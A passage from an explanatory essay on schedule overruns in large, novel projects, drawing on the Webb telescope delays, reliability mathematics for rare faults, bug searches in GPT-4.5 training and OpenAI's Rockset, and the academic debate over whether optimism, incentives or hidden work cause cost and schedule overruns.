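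An independent board found little wrong with how planners had built the schedule (NASA, 2018). The schedule had the right level of detail and passed a standard check for errors. But from July 2017 to March 2018, the project completed only about half of its scheduled tasks.

The sunshield caused several of the problems. Unfolding it for the first time took longer than planned, and analysis showed that later attempts would be no faster. The sunshield also tore during testing, and engineers had to find ways to stop it snagging. Nobody could have estimated this work accurately, because nobody had unfolded such a sunshield before.

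Other delays came from ordinary mistakes. Workers cleaned the propulsion valves with the wrong solvent because nobody had checked with the manufacturer, and the valves had to come out of the spacecraft for repair or replacement. This was a knowable unknown, since one phone call could have prevented it. In another case, faulty test wiring applied too much voltage to some sensors. An inspector should have caught the error but took the technician's word that the wiring was correct.

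Mistakes like these can happen on any spacecraft, but Webb's complexity made them unusually expensive. Its parts were so closely integrated that, according to the board, a very small error could delay the project by months and add tens of millions of dollars to its cost. At the project's spending rate of $34.7 million a month, a 29-month delay would cost about $1 billion.

The most damaging mistake came from a precaution. Engineers worried that the fasteners on the sunshield's covers might snag the thin membrane, so workers tightened the lock nuts only until they were level with the ends of the bolts. As a result, the nuts didn't lock properly, and when engineers later ran a test at the noise levels of a launch, fasteners came loose and fell into the spacecraft.

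The board ran its schedule simulation with and without the loose-fastener problem. Including it moved the date by which the telescope had a 70% chance of being ready by seven months, from 1 August 2020 to 7 March 2021. The fault was already there before the test, but no analyst had a reason to include it in the simulation. The board called such faults "embedded problems". Engineers also call them latent faults, meaning defects that have not yet caused a visible failure.

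The board's chairman, Tom Young, blamed more than hidden work. His *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2018) listed five causes of the 29-month delay: human errors, embedded problems, lack of experience with parts such as the sunshield, the complexity of the system, and "excessive optimism". Young did not say how much of the delay each had caused. Optimism and lack of experience may also be hard to separate, since people who have never built a sunshield have little to correct their expectations.

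The March 2021 date included some reserve for surprises, but Young told Congress that it made no allowance for another error that delayed the project by several months, or for unfolding the sunshield more than twice in the remaining tests. The board could not have said what the next fault would be, but it had good reason to expect one. It had recommended a search for more embedded problems because it thought some might remain.

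By October 2019 the project had used about 76% of its reserve, and GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* reported only a 12% chance of meeting the March 2021 date. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, nearly nine months after that date and about 90 months later than NASA originally planned. The telescope accounted for only part of the final delay. The pandemic slowed the work, and GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) reported that problems with the launch rocket were likely to push the date back further. But repairing and strengthening the sunshield had also used up reserve faster than expected.

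## Rare bugs and the time it takes to find them

Engineers discovered the loose fasteners on the Webb telescope only when a test shook them free. Other latent faults are harder to find because they cause a failure only once in millions of hours, even under the right conditions, so normal testing misses most of them. They start to cause failures when the full system runs, and each can take from an afternoon to several months to track down.

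### Why tests miss rare faults

Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour on each device. Divide a test of *T* hours into *n* short intervals. The chance of no failure in one interval is about 1 − *rT*/*n*, so the chance of none in the whole test is (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

P(no failure) = exp(−*rT*)

If a fault occurs on average once in 10 million device-hours, where a device-hour is one device running for one hour, engineers are unlikely to see it in a small test. Running ten devices for six weeks gives them about 10,000 device-hours, so the expected number of faults, *rT*, is about 0.001, and they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A full system of 100,000 devices collects 10 million device-hours every 100 hours, so the same fault occurs about every four days.

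If this fault occurs on average once per 10 million device-hours, the engineers would need about 30 million device-hours for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it would then be exp(−3), or about 5%. Their ten devices would need more than 340 years to accumulate that many hours. The full system, with 100,000 devices, would need 12.5 days, which makes it the first adequate test of the fault.

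A large system can also contain many such faults. If there were 1,000, all equally rare, the six-week test would reveal about one. The engineers would repair it and might reasonably think that testing had gone well. The other 999 would together cause about ten failures an hour at full scale.

The formula assumes that the rate is the same in the test as in use. This assumption is weakest for software, which does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the start, and only the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If the test inputs never include the combination that triggers a fault, its rate in the test is zero, and more of the same testing will not reveal it.

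### Faults that strike once in 5,000 years

In 1984 the IBM researcher Edward Adams published a study of how often individual software faults caused problems for the company's customers. The rates varied enormously, and about a third of the faults were so rare that a single machine would run for roughly 5,000 years, on average, before hitting any given one. Customers found them only because IBM had so many machines in use. Across 10,000 machines, each such fault would appear about every six months.

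Adams asked when customers should install repairs for faults they had not yet encountered. Each repair carries a risk, because programmers sometimes introduce new errors while fixing old ones. Adams found that most of the benefit came from repairing a few frequent faults, which users discovered early in a program's life. Once a program's users had together run it for hundreds of months, a typical customer did better to wait until a fault occurred than to install every available repair.

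That advice is sensible for someone with one computer, but not for a project that runs 100,000 machines as a single system. A fault that occurs on average once every 5,000 years on one machine would occur about every 18 days across the whole system.

Faults also cluster in particular parts of a program. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, a study of two releases of a major commercial product, found that a very small number of modules contained most of the faults discovered in operation. Engineers could save a lot of time by searching those modules first if they could identify them. Test results are a poor guide, because the modules with the most faults in testing are not necessarily the ones that fail in use.

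### Why the next fault takes longer to find

Frequent faults cause failures sooner, so engineers usually find and repair them first. The faults that remain are rarer, and each takes longer to show itself. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly ran a program until it failed, repaired the bug and ran it again:

| Bugs removed | Failures per million inputs |
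|---|---|
| 1 | 980,300 |
| 2 | 106,800 |
| 3 | 2,602 |
| 4 | 2,104 |
| 5 | 1,176 |
| 6 | 766 |

Butler and Finelli fitted a curve in which each repair divides the failure rate by the same factor, about four. On that curve, each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before, and about three times as long as all the earlier ones combined.

The fit is rough. Most of the improvement came from the second and third repairs, and each of the last three cut the failure rate by less than half. The constant also ranged from 1.7 to 37 across the six programs in the experiment, which greatly affects any forecast of a finish date. If the first bug takes an hour of running to appear, the tenth would take less than six days with a constant of 1.7 but nearly 39 years with the first program's constant. A team that has found only a few bugs cannot tell which constant applies to its program.

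### How much reliability a test can prove

Some systems, such as aircraft controls, must have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure, though a good estimate of the rate would require more than one. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies of the system running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Few projects can afford more than ten.

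Butler and Finelli used the fitted curves to estimate how long testing would take if testers repaired bugs as they found them and extrapolated the improvement. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs from the first program before its predicted failure rate was low enough, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

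Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same standard would take 1.3 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day, and 1.1 million years for one that receives ten a second. Butler and Finelli warn that even the 1.3-year figure is optimistic, since slower systems usually do more work on each input and someone has to check each answer.

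A long run without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if testers treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *x* hours is

P(no failure for *x* more hours) = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Testers who know more about the system at the outset can be more confident, but part of their confidence then comes from that knowledge rather than from the test. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

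Engineers still find reliability predictions useful. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) combined them with safety criteria and rules for when to stop testing, and applied the method to the Space Shuttle's flight software. He argued that predictions can increase trust in such software, which is a weaker claim than saying they can prove it safe.

Most frontier projects do not need a failure rate nearly as low as one in 10 billion hours. But the more parts a system has, the more reliable each part has to be. If any one failure stops the whole system, 100,000 devices will average 100 hours between stoppages only if each device fails no more than once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli's "ultrareliable" range begins at that rate.

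### From the first failure to a working repair

Engineers have to wait for a rare fault to cause a failure, then reproduce the failure, diagnose its cause and repair the fault. Some of these stages are much easier to estimate than others.

The wait for a rare fault to recur is the easiest part of the search to estimate, provided the fault has already occurred a few times. If *n* devices each fail at rate *r*, the average wait for the next failure is 1/(*nr*), and about one wait in twenty lasts more than three times the average. The formula can't be used for a fault that has never occurred, because its rate is unknown.

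Reproducing a failure means making it happen on demand, so that engineers can study it without waiting. This is easy if the program does exactly the same thing every time it runs. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes how its engineers try to keep language model training repeatable in this way. They maintain a modified copy of an open-source training program, into which they merged outside changes 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, they run 50 training steps and check that the model's error, the size of its updates and the peak memory use exactly match those of an earlier run. If anything differs, they search for the change responsible by repeatedly halving the list of candidates, which can find one bad change among 64 in six tests.

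This check catches faults that a merge introduces if they alter the results within 50 steps. It will miss a fault that was already in both versions, and it will usually miss a new fault that crashes the program once in 1,000 steps, because a 50-step run has only about a 5% chance of crashing.

Diagnosis is the hardest stage to estimate. Its length depends mainly on whether engineers already suspect the true cause and how soon they test it. They can estimate how long it will take to test each suspected cause, but not how long it will take to think of one they haven't yet considered.

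Once engineers know the cause of a rare bug, they can often estimate the repair as they would any other task. In software, it may be a change to one line. Checking that the repair worked requires more waiting, because a rare failure would probably not have recurred for a while anyway. To be about 95% sure that the fault is gone, engineers need a run without failures that lasts three times the average interval between failures.

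Suppose a system crashes every 100 hours on average and engineers have five suspected causes. They disable one at a time and wait. If the real cause is the last one they try, ruling out each of the other four takes about 100 hours, the average wait for the next crash. Confirming the fifth takes 300 hours without a crash. The total is about 700 hours, or 29 days, even if writing the repair takes ten minutes. If the system crashed every 1,000 hours on average instead, the same search would take about 290 days.

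Engineers can find rare bugs faster by running several copies of the system or examining each crash more closely. But a frontier project often has only one full-size system, and smaller copies produce fewer failures.

### The GPT-4.5 training run

OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5, a large language model released in 2025, is a good example of a bug search in which the possible causes were ranked in the wrong order. To train such a model, many thousands of chips work together to adjust its internal numbers over many steps. Three members of the team described the work in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a discussion OpenAI published in 2025.

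The GPT-4.5 team expected bugs. One member remarked that a run was very unlikely to launch without any, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes on a discussion of the project. The run was too big for a single cluster of chips, so the team had to coordinate several. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted article based on the same discussion, explains that with ten times as many chips, failures anywhere in the system come about ten times as often, even if each chip is as reliable as before. Failure rates were high early in the run, when the hardware was new, and dropped considerably later, so a forecast based on the early weeks would have been too pessimistic about hardware.

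One problem showed up as a crash perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps. These crashes were easy to dismiss because they were rare and the team could restart the run. Several other problems had different symptoms and seemed unrelated.

The team listed possible causes and voted on them. Hamamoto writes that the team first suspected the complicated programs OpenAI had written in-house to run calculations on the chips. The real cause, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, a free software library that much of the AI industry uses. The function simply adds up a list of numbers, but with certain data it took a rarely used path through its code and accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory.

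Someone found the bug by reading the code and noticing a path that most users would probably never trigger but OpenAI did. When the engineers fixed the line, all the outstanding problems disappeared, including those whose symptoms had looked unrelated. A wrong memory access can do different damage depending on what is stored there, which probably explains how one bug produced so many symptoms.

The vote was reasonable, even though it was wrong. One company's new code is usually more likely to contain a bug than a basic function that thousands of programmers call every day. But heavy use mostly tests the common paths. OpenAI used its own code for most calculations and PyTorch only for unusual cases, so its calls to the sum function may have been unusual as well. Stories like this one also reflect a selection effect. When the first guess is right, the search is short and people rarely tell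 the story, so the searches that delay a project are mostly those in which sensible guesses were wrong.

Neither Deciphr AI nor Hamamoto says how much time the team lost to this bug. One speaker in the discussion recalled that the team's tracker had at one stage projected a finish something like two years away, and that the estimate came down to something realistic as the team fixed problems and the run sped up. Several repairs and improvements contributed to that change, so it doesn't show how much the sum bug mattered. It does suggest that a forecast made in the first weeks of a frontier project can also be far too pessimistic.

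### Two bugs that looked like one

*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a search at OpenAI for the cause of crashes in Rockset, a data system that ChatGPT uses to search through conversations and connected documents. When a function finishes, the computer reads the address of the next instruction from an area of memory called the stack. In these crashes, it then jumped to an address that contained no code. Sometimes the stored address was blank, and sometimes the computer's record of its position in the stack was off by eight bytes.

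The engineers assumed that all the crashes had the same cause. They ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They also ruled out the code that handles exceptions, which are the signals a program uses to abandon a task when something goes wrong, because some crashes happened where the program used no exceptions. They spent a few days reconstructing a single crash in detail and then studied the operating system, but found nothing that fitted the crashes.

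The engineers made progress only when they stopped studying individual crashes and looked at all of them together. A script examined the memory snapshots from every Rockset crash in the previous year and sorted them by symptom. The eight-byte crashes all came from one region and had a clear start date. The engineers traced them to a single physical machine with a faulty processor, and the crashes stopped when they took that machine out of service. The blank-address crashes were scattered across many regions, and every one had happened while the program was handling an exception.

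Evidence from each bug had counted against the correct explanation of the other. The blank-address crashes were too widespread to come from one bad machine, and the eight-byte crashes had nothing to do with exceptions. Even careful reasoning could not have found a single cause for both, because there wasn't one.

The blank-address crashes came from GNU libunwind, an open-source library that restores the processor's state after an exception. The library kept a saved copy of that state on the stack, but it moved the stack position one instruction too early, before it had finished reading the copy. This could cause a crash only if the operating system interrupted the program before the next instruction, a gap of about a ten-billionth of a second, and overwrote the copy.

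The engineers at first thought this was far too unlikely to explain more than a dozen crashes a day. Bronson checked with rough arithmetic:

- Rockset interrupts itself about every hundredth of a second of processor time, so the chance that an interruption lands in the gap is about 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ for each exception.
- An overloaded machine can produce about 10⁴ exceptions a second, so it should crash about once every 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours.

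A program with the same interruptions but one exception a second would crash about once every three years. Programmers would probably blame something else and restart it, which helps explain how the bug survived for more than 18 years in a widely used library.

The bug appeared in Rockset because, earlier in 2026, engineers added a function call to the code that handles the interruptions, which made that code use more of the stack. Before the change, the code may not have reached far enough to overwrite the saved copy, and there were no crashes of this kind. Afterwards, they were infrequent until the load on some parts of the system increased.

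The bug was a knowable unknown in principle, since anyone could have read the faulty lines. But finding it deliberately would have meant checking every library the program relied on for mistakes that had never caused the program trouble.

Bronson gives times for parts of the search but no total. The engineers spent a few days on one crash and several weeks trying, without success, to make the bad machine fail under controlled conditions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026) says it took "weeks" to explain the crashes. Neither source reports a missed deadline. Rockset was already in service, and it keeps duplicates of the machines that answer queries, so a crash had little effect on users. The case is therefore evidence of how long diagnosis can take, but not of how much it delays a project.

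### Estimating how many causes are still unseen

Engineers who keep a log of crashes can estimate how often they will meet a cause they have not seen before. The method is known as the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If the log contains *N* crashes, and *n*₁ of them have a cause that appears only once, the chance that the next crash will have a new cause is about

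*n*₁ / *N*

If 25 of 200 crashes have causes seen only once, about 12.5% of future crashes should have causes not in the log. This is because any crash in the log could have been the last to arrive. It would then have looked new only if none of the other 199 had the same cause, which is true of 25 of the 200.

Engineers can use the estimate to plan a schedule. Suppose the 200 crashes happened over 100 days, and they have since repaired every cause in the log without introducing new faults. Crashes should fall from two a day to one every four days, all from causes not in the log.

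Crashes with new causes can still take up most of the engineers' time. If the engineers had left the known faults unfixed, and each crash took one hour to deal with when its cause was familiar and 40 hours when it was new, the next 200 crashes would need 175 hours for the familiar causes and up to 1,000 hours for the new ones. The 40-hour figure is the least reliable part of this estimate, because it comes from past diagnoses and the next one may be very different.

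The estimate also depends on whether the engineers identified each cause correctly. Anyone who sorted the GPT-4.5 problems by symptom would have counted one bug as several, and the Rockset engineers counted two bugs as one.

Good–Turing works only while future crashes come from the same mix of causes as past ones. If a project adds more devices and each fails independently, the mix stays the same, so 12.5% of crashes still have new causes. With ten times as many devices, though, those crashes happen ten times as often.

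But some faults arise between devices, for instance when two of them send data at the same moment. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of devices. Suppose that in a small trial, 199 of 200 crashes come from single devices and one comes from a pair:

| Size of system | Crashes from single devices | Crashes from pairs | Share from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 199 | 1 | 0.5% |
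| 10 times larger | 1,990 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 times larger | 19,900 | 10,000 | 33% |

A kind of fault that rarely appeared in the trial causes a third of the crashes in the full system. If those crashes have many different causes, nearly all of the causes will be new to the engineers, who could have learned almost nothing about them from the trial's log.

A change in conditions can have the same effect without any growth. Before OpenAI altered Rockset's interruption code, the libunwind bug caused no crashes, so even a perfect log covering many years would have contained no sign of it. Frontier projects change scale and conditions all the time, so the estimate is least reliable for the projects where it is most needed. It is safer to treat the estimate as a lower limit on the share of surprises to come than as a forecast.

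### Whether AI shortens the search

AI sped up part of the Rockset investigation. ChatGPT wrote the script that sorted a year of crashes, which Bronson describes as the turning point. The engineers had tried inspecting the snapshots by hand, but this was too laborious to produce reliable data. ChatGPT had not solved the puzzle earlier, when the engineers were studying single crashes. Every explanation that they or ChatGPT produced had strong evidence against it, because the data mixed the two bugs together.

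Bronson does not estimate how much time the script saved, and one investigation without a comparison cannot show how much faster diagnosis has become. AI can also shorten some stages more than others. In the example of the system that crashes every 100 hours, an assistant that picked the right suspect first would cut the search from 700 hours to 300. A better diagnosis would not shorten the remaining 300 hours, which are spent waiting to see whether the crash comes back.

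## Whether optimism, incentives or ignorance explains the overruns

When a project loses two months to a bug that nobody suspected, it finishes late partly because its schedule left no room for such bugs, though its managers will blame the bug. Whoever promised the date may have expected things to go well, wanted the project approved, or not known that such bugs were likely. The project finishes on the same late date in each case, so the date alone cannot show which explanation is right.

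The explanations differ in what they predict about a large number of projects. Selection has its own column because it can cause overruns without optimism or dishonesty.

| | Optimism | Incentives | Selection | Hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do overruns grow with novelty? | Only if novelty makes planners more optimistic | Only if novelty makes a low estimate harder to challenge | Yes, because estimates vary more | Yes |
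| Do they persist when nobody gains from a low estimate? | Yes | No | Yes, if someone still chooses between estimates | Yes |
| Do they shrink with experience? | Slowly, if at all | No, unless penalties rise | Yes, if estimates become more accurate | Yes, when engineers repeat a design |
| Do errors fall on both sides of the estimate? | No, most estimates are too low | No, most are too low | Yes for all estimates, but not for the chosen ones | It depends on the size of the surprises |

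### Novelty, motive and experience

Weapons, drug and chemical plant projects overrun more when they are more novel. Hidden work and selection would produce this pattern without further assumptions. Optimism and incentives can explain it only with an added assumption, for example that officials find it harder to dispute a low estimate for something nobody has built. The pattern therefore favours hidden work and selection but doesn't rule out optimism or incentives.

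People also underestimate when they gain nothing by it, as the students did with their theses. RAND excluded estimates that managers had ordered estimators to reduce, yet the remaining early estimates for pioneer plants were still far too low. Overruns can therefore happen without deception, but deception can add to them. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes a planner who said that planners often know a project's real cost but find it hard to tell politicians and private backers, who know that a high figure reduces the chance of national funding. Neither optimism nor ignorance explains that planner's low estimates.

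Engineers who repeat a design should meet fewer surprises each time. Forecasters can also learn from past projects how much time surprises usually take, even if the surprises themselves are always different, but they seem to do so rarely. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) reports that the bias in forecasts for public investment projects stayed constant over 86 years of data. Technology changed a great deal in that time, so ignorance can explain why builders kept meeting new problems, but not why forecasters never allowed more time and money for them.

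### Why so much of the error is bias

A standard formula helps with the puzzle that Marshall and Meckling left, of why so much of the error in weapon estimates was bias instead of scatter:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The slippage factors of the ten systems average 1.54, so the bias is 0.54. Its square, 0.29, is 64% of the mean squared error of 0.45. For the unit costs of the 22 systems, corrected for inflation and quantity, bias makes up 29% or 36% of the mean squared error, depending on which analyst made the corrections. The bias therefore needs more explaining for time than for cost, though ten systems are too few to be sure of the difference.

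Selection can turn random errors in estimates into a bias toward short schedules, as the example of the five bidders showed. Another explanation is that most surprises add work to the plan. Some remove work, such as when a part passes a test that engineers had expected to repeat, but they can save no more time than the plan already contains. There is no such limit on the time that surprises can add. A plan that leaves out surprises will therefore be too short on average, even if the planner has estimated every listed task fairly.

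Suppose the listed tasks should take 36 months, with errors that fall equally on both sides and have a standard deviation of 4 months. The project also faces *n* possible problems that nobody has listed. Each has an independent chance *p* of happening and would add *d* months. Together they add an average of *npd* months, with a standard deviation of *d*√(*np*(1 − *p*)). The average grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Many small surprises therefore produce mostly bias, and a few large ones produce mostly scatter:

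| | Twenty possible surprises of 3 months | One possible surprise of 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each surprise | 20% | 20% |
| Average delay | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chance of finishing late | 97% | 60% |
| Share of mean squared error that is bias | 76% | 20% |

RAND's ten systems, which all finished late, look more like the project with many small surprises.

The planner facing twenty small surprises is honest and estimates every listed task fairly, yet still finishes late 97% of the time. This undermines Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors should fall on both sides of the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that errors in transport estimates are not symmetrical (p < 0.001), but that result doesn't rule out honest errors.

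Errors are also less one-sided in some fields than in others. Budzier, in *Infrastructure Project Procurement, Management, and Cost Containment*, gives figures from a database of projects that Oxford researchers had compiled by mid-2022:

| Type of project | Projects over budget | Average cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 6 in 10 | 16% | 36% |
| Rail | 7 in 10 | 39% | 32% |
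| Buildings | 7 in 10 | 62% | 32% |
| Information technology | 4 in 10 | 73% | 43% |
| Dams | 7 in 10 | 75% | 44% |
| Olympic Games | 10 in 10 | 157% | 0% |

Most IT projects cost no more than their estimates, but the average overrun is 73%. A few very large surprises would produce the pattern in the table, whereas optimism about every project would push most of them over budget.

Costs and schedules overrun differently. Dams exceed their budgets by nearly five times as much as roads do, but their schedules by only slightly more. The Olympics have no schedule overrun because the organisers cannot move the opening date. If work runs late, they spend more or leave it unfinished, as Montreal did with its stadium roof.

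### What a planner could have known

Those who attribute overruns to the planning fallacy have a good reply to the argument about lopsided surprises. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, planners know that scope changes, difficult ground and bad weather happen, but underestimate them in project after project. A forecaster who cannot name the next surprise may still know that past projects had many, and one who knows this but allows no time for surprises is committing the planning fallacy.

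The reply applies wherever planners have a usable record of similar projects. Suppose those projects needed an average of 12 months of work that was missing from their plans, and a planner promised to finish a new project in 36 months but took 66. The planner could have predicted 12 of the 30 months of delay from the record. If the planner had promised 48 months instead, the project would still have been 18 months late.

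Hidden work explains why this project took 66 months, but not why the planner promised 36 months instead of 48. The planning fallacy, a form of optimism, could explain the low promise, but so could pressure from a sponsor or the selection of an unusually low estimate.

The reply leaves two disagreements unresolved. One is about motive, because a planner who sincerely hopes for the best and one who wants to please a minister can leave the same 12 months out of a schedule. The other is about how well past projects predict the delays in a new one. If the new project is more novel than any past project, its surprises might add 20 months on average, and a planner who allowed the usual 12 would be 8 months short on average through no fault of their own. This excuse is fairly weak for chemical plants, because RAND's equation could predict most of the missing cost, but it is much stronger for something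 like Webb's sunshield.

### Flyvbjerg and his critics

The best-known version of this argument concerns the cost of transport projects. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) argued that Flyvbjerg's 2002 study posed a false dichotomy, "error or lie", because it left out the complexity of real projects.

Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who divide researchers into two schools. "Evolutionists" think that projects overrun because their scope and definition change between the first idea and completion. "Psycho-strategists" blame deception, the planning fallacy and unjustified optimism. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui accept that deception and optimism influence some estimates, but say no evidence shows that they are the main cause.

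Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had never asked anyone to choose between delusion and deception, since both can affect the same project. This does not answer the objection, which was that delusion and deception are both forms of bias and that other causes exist. Their stronger reply is that scope changes cause overruns but are not the root cause. In their account, bias leads planners to underestimate the scope, which then grows during construction.

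Whether bias is the root cause depends on whether the aim is to promise a more accurate date or to finish sooner. If the planner in the earlier example had corrected for bias and promised 66 months, there would have been no overrun, but the project would have taken just as long. If the engineers had instead reduced the hidden work by finding the problems sooner, and finished in 50 months, the project would still have been 14 months late.

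#### The quarrel over baselines

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure overruns from the budget at the time a contract is signed. Flyvbjerg measures them from the decision to build, which usually comes earlier. *Make or Break*, which criticises studies that look only at cost increases, agrees that the earlier baseline gives larger overruns.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the contract baseline for judging contractors. To test whether decision-makers had accurate figures, they use the earlier baseline from the decision to build, with good reason, since a budget drawn up after the decision cannot have informed it. The contract baseline would also hide scope changes made before signing, so it is a poor choice for critics who think scope changes are the main cause of overruns. Even the decision to build may be too late a starting point. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the real commitment often comes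 well before the formal one, and in Eliasson's Swedish data most of the cost growth happened before the final go-ahead.

#### The quarrel over data

The critics called Flyvbjerg's sample of 258 projects unrepresentative and too small, and calculated that it needed 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly replied that the size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, just as a poll of Iceland needs about as many people as a poll of the United States. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, but argued that badly run projects were the least likely to release their figures, so the true overruns were probably larger.

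Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an Australian study of 836 transport projects in which only 34% went over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found serious faults in the study. The Australian researchers had assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects that lacked data on early costs, and they had removed 56 projects with very large overruns from a commercial database of 542. In a separate set of 51 projects that the researchers had checked by hand, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52%.

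Removing the 56 projects would have greatly lowered the average overrun, but it would have had less effect on the share of projects over budget, which would rise from 34% to about 40% if they were all put back. The missing early costs are a more serious problem, because nobody knows how many more projects would show overruns if those costs were included. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also pointed to one of Love's own studies, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects cost more than their contract budgets.

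Flyvbjerg's own figures have changed too. In the 2002 study, 86% of transport projects went over budget. In 2022 figures from Budzier, a co-author of the reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, only six or seven in ten road and rail projects did, measured from the same baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that larger samples had confirmed the 2002 results, but this fits the average overruns, which were only four to six percentage points lower, better than the share of projects over budget. Transport cost estimates are still biased, but underestimates are less common than the 2002 figure suggested.

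#### Later exchanges

Flyvbjerg's critics called his findings "fake news". In *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) advised researchers without a strong statistical background to leave statistics to others. They said the critics had ignored 13 of the 14 statistical errors that Flyvbjerg's team had listed and had quietly corrected the other, a recommendation to measure uncertainty by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is a poor guide when a few overruns are enormous.

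*On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) said that the evidence for the planning fallacy rested on "methodological artifacts" and that its supporters felt compelled to explain almost everything about projects with one theory. *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy* (Ika, Pinto and Love, 2022) added Hirschman's hiding hand as a second principle of how projects behave. The objection to a single theory is fair, since *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* attributes overruns to optimism alone, while also allowing that the bias may be deliberate. But the critics have not explained why planners who have seen scope grow on project after project still budget as though it will not.

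### Two groups of researchers who rarely cite each other

Other researchers are divided in the same way. Chapman and Quang (2021), in *Major Project Risk Management*, searched for work published between 1960 and 2019 on the root causes of trouble in large projects. They found 79 papers that attributed the trouble to either the inside view or technical or human complexity. Only seven papers considered both.

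Chapman and Quang also mapped the citations among 1,667 documents, of which 1,514 concerned complexity and 153 the inside view. Very few citations linked the two groups. The map probably exaggerates the split, because they found the documents on the inside view by searching for four authors, including Kahneman and Tversky, who studied the psychology of judgement and had little reason to cite research on project management. The count of seven papers does not depend on that search.

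The two groups disagree partly because they study different stages of a project. Researchers who study the inside view mostly examine the estimate that wins approval, while researchers who study complexity examine what happens once work begins. The first group wants planners to add contingency and the second wants managers to find and prevent problems, but a project can do both.

The seven papers mostly describe how complexity makes estimates more optimistic. For example, a large dam is so complicated to engineer that designers may settle on favourable assumptions and so underestimate its cost and time. Chapman and Quang found little on the reverse effect, in which an optimistic date makes the project itself harder. That effect is plausible, because a team with too little time may skip tests or start building before the design is ready. Owners had rushed several of the most delayed pioneer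 plants.

### Data that would separate the causes

*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) points out that honest optimism and deception lead to the same inaccurate forecasts. Records of estimates and results therefore cannot distinguish between them. Studies that compare many projects have a similar limit. For example, *Planning for the planning fallacy* relates time and cost overruns to several project characteristics at once. This can help predict which projects will run late, but it cannot show what their planners believed.

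Researchers would need three forecasts made at the same time for each project: the official date, a confidential forecast from the engineers, with a reward for accuracy, and a forecast by an outsider who knows only how similar projects turned out. The delay then divides into three parts:

actual − official = (confidential − official) + (outsider − confidential) + (actual − outsider)

Suppose the official forecast is 36 months, the engineers privately expect 42, an outsider using the record of past projects predicts 50, and the project takes 60. The engineers expected 6 of the 24 months of delay, but the official forecast left them out, which points to incentives. The engineers missed another 8 because they did not use the record, which points to optimism. The record could not predict the last 10.

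On a single project, those last 10 months could be bad luck. Over many projects, the outsider's errors should average about zero if past projects are a good guide. If the outsider's forecasts were consistently too short, and fell further short for novel projects, that would be evidence that new technology involves more unforeseen work than past projects suggest. Selection could produce the same result, so researchers would also need forecasts for projects that nobody chose to build, or a design like Jørgensen's, in which every estimator does the work.

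A log of unplanned tasks would also help if it recorded whether anyone on the project had foreseen each one. Researchers would have to interview the staff before work began so that hindsight didn't distort their answers.

Even these data would not separate the causes perfectly. If a bonus for finishing early has made the engineers sincerely optimistic, an effect of incentives will appear as optimism in their confidential forecasts. If an optimistic date leads a team to skip a test, the fault that the test would have caught will appear in the log as hidden work.

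## Correcting an estimate with the record of similar projects

A forecaster can correct a project's estimated completion date by using the results of similar finished projects. Those results include the effects of optimism, incentives and hidden work, so a sponsor can judge how far to trust the date without knowing which of these made it too early. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a method for making this correction, and several governments now use a simpler version.

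### Moving an estimate towards the average

The 1977 procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class of finished cases.
2. Find the average result in the class and how widely the results vary.
3. Ask an expert for an estimate based on the details of the case at hand.
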